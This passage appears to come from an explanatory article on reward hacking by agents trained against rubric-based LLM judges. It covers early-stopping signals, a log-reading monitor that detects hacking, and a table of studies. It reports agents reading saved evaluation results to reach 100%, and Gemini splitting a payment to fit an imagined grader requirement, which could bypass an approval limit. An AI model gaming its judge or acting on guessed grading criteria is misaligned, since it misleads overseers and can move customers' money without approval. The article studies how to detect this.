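In the billing task, the linked approval check already works as an anchor, and the credit's status in the database could anchor the criterion about pending work. However, reliable checks take work to write, and an anchored criterion gives no partial credit when its check fails. Checks also don't help with the padded reply, because no record shows whether a customer needed the extra two pages.

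### Stopping early

If quality peaks during training, developers can keep the version from that point. They can't find that point from the training judge's score, because in the runs with GPT-4o-mini that score was still at or near its highest when training ended.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, sample answers, and measure how probable the model finds each answer with and without the rubric in view. With ℓ as the average log-probability per token:

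Δ = ℓ(without rubric) − ℓ(with rubric)

Δ is usually negative and moves towards zero as the answers the model writes without seeing the rubric become more like those it would write with the rubric in view. In the four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. In the weak-judge medical runs at three model sizes, stopping at Δ's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, while choosing the version that the training judge scored highest lost 0.45% to 1.81%, so the benefit was small. Δ also can't reveal a criterion missing from the rubric, because it compares the model with its own attempt to follow that rubric.

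Wang and colleagues instead had an agent read the training logs, compare early answers with late ones, and look for a growing shortcut. It had access only to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores. Across the six runs with hacking, the best version identified when hacking began to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined steps in isolation each missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Reading logs requires model calls, and stopping training early forgoes whatever the agent being trained would still have learned about the rest of the task.

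### How close these experiments are to office work

| Study | Model trained | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7B to 32B | Medicine, science |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Instruction following, medicine |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | Medicine, science |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Qwen3, 4B and 8B | Medicine, science, dialogue, writing |
| Lyu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics |
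| Lin and colleagues | Three models, 4B to 30B | Questions about long documents |

All of these models were trained to write answers, and none called business tools, changed company records or dealt with a customer, so any conclusion about enterprise agents is an inference. The basic mechanism should carry over, because GRPO reinforces whatever scores well in any setting, though the rates and timing of exploitation may differ. Database checks leave an enterprise agent less room to exploit the judge, but the agent also writes notes and messages that the judge may treat as evidence.

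An agent with tools may also find the answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), agents that could read saved results from earlier evaluations scored 100% on a set of contract-analysis tasks, compared with 68.1% in a clean test without tools. No reinforcement learning was involved, and the remedy was to remove the files.

Bank-World describes a banking agent guessing how it would be graded. In a development run, Gemini had to pay a customer $204. Rupawalla reports that Gemini considered a single credit, then reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions, and not one", and posted $121 and $83 separately. The customer received the right amount, and the split broke no rule.

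This single evaluation attempt doesn't show that training on rubric scores caused the guess. But the agent based its choice of how to move a customer's money on a requirement it had imagined. Splitting Harbour Dental's $180.00 credit the same way would put both parts below the billing handbook's approval limit, so the same guess could lead to an unapproved payment.
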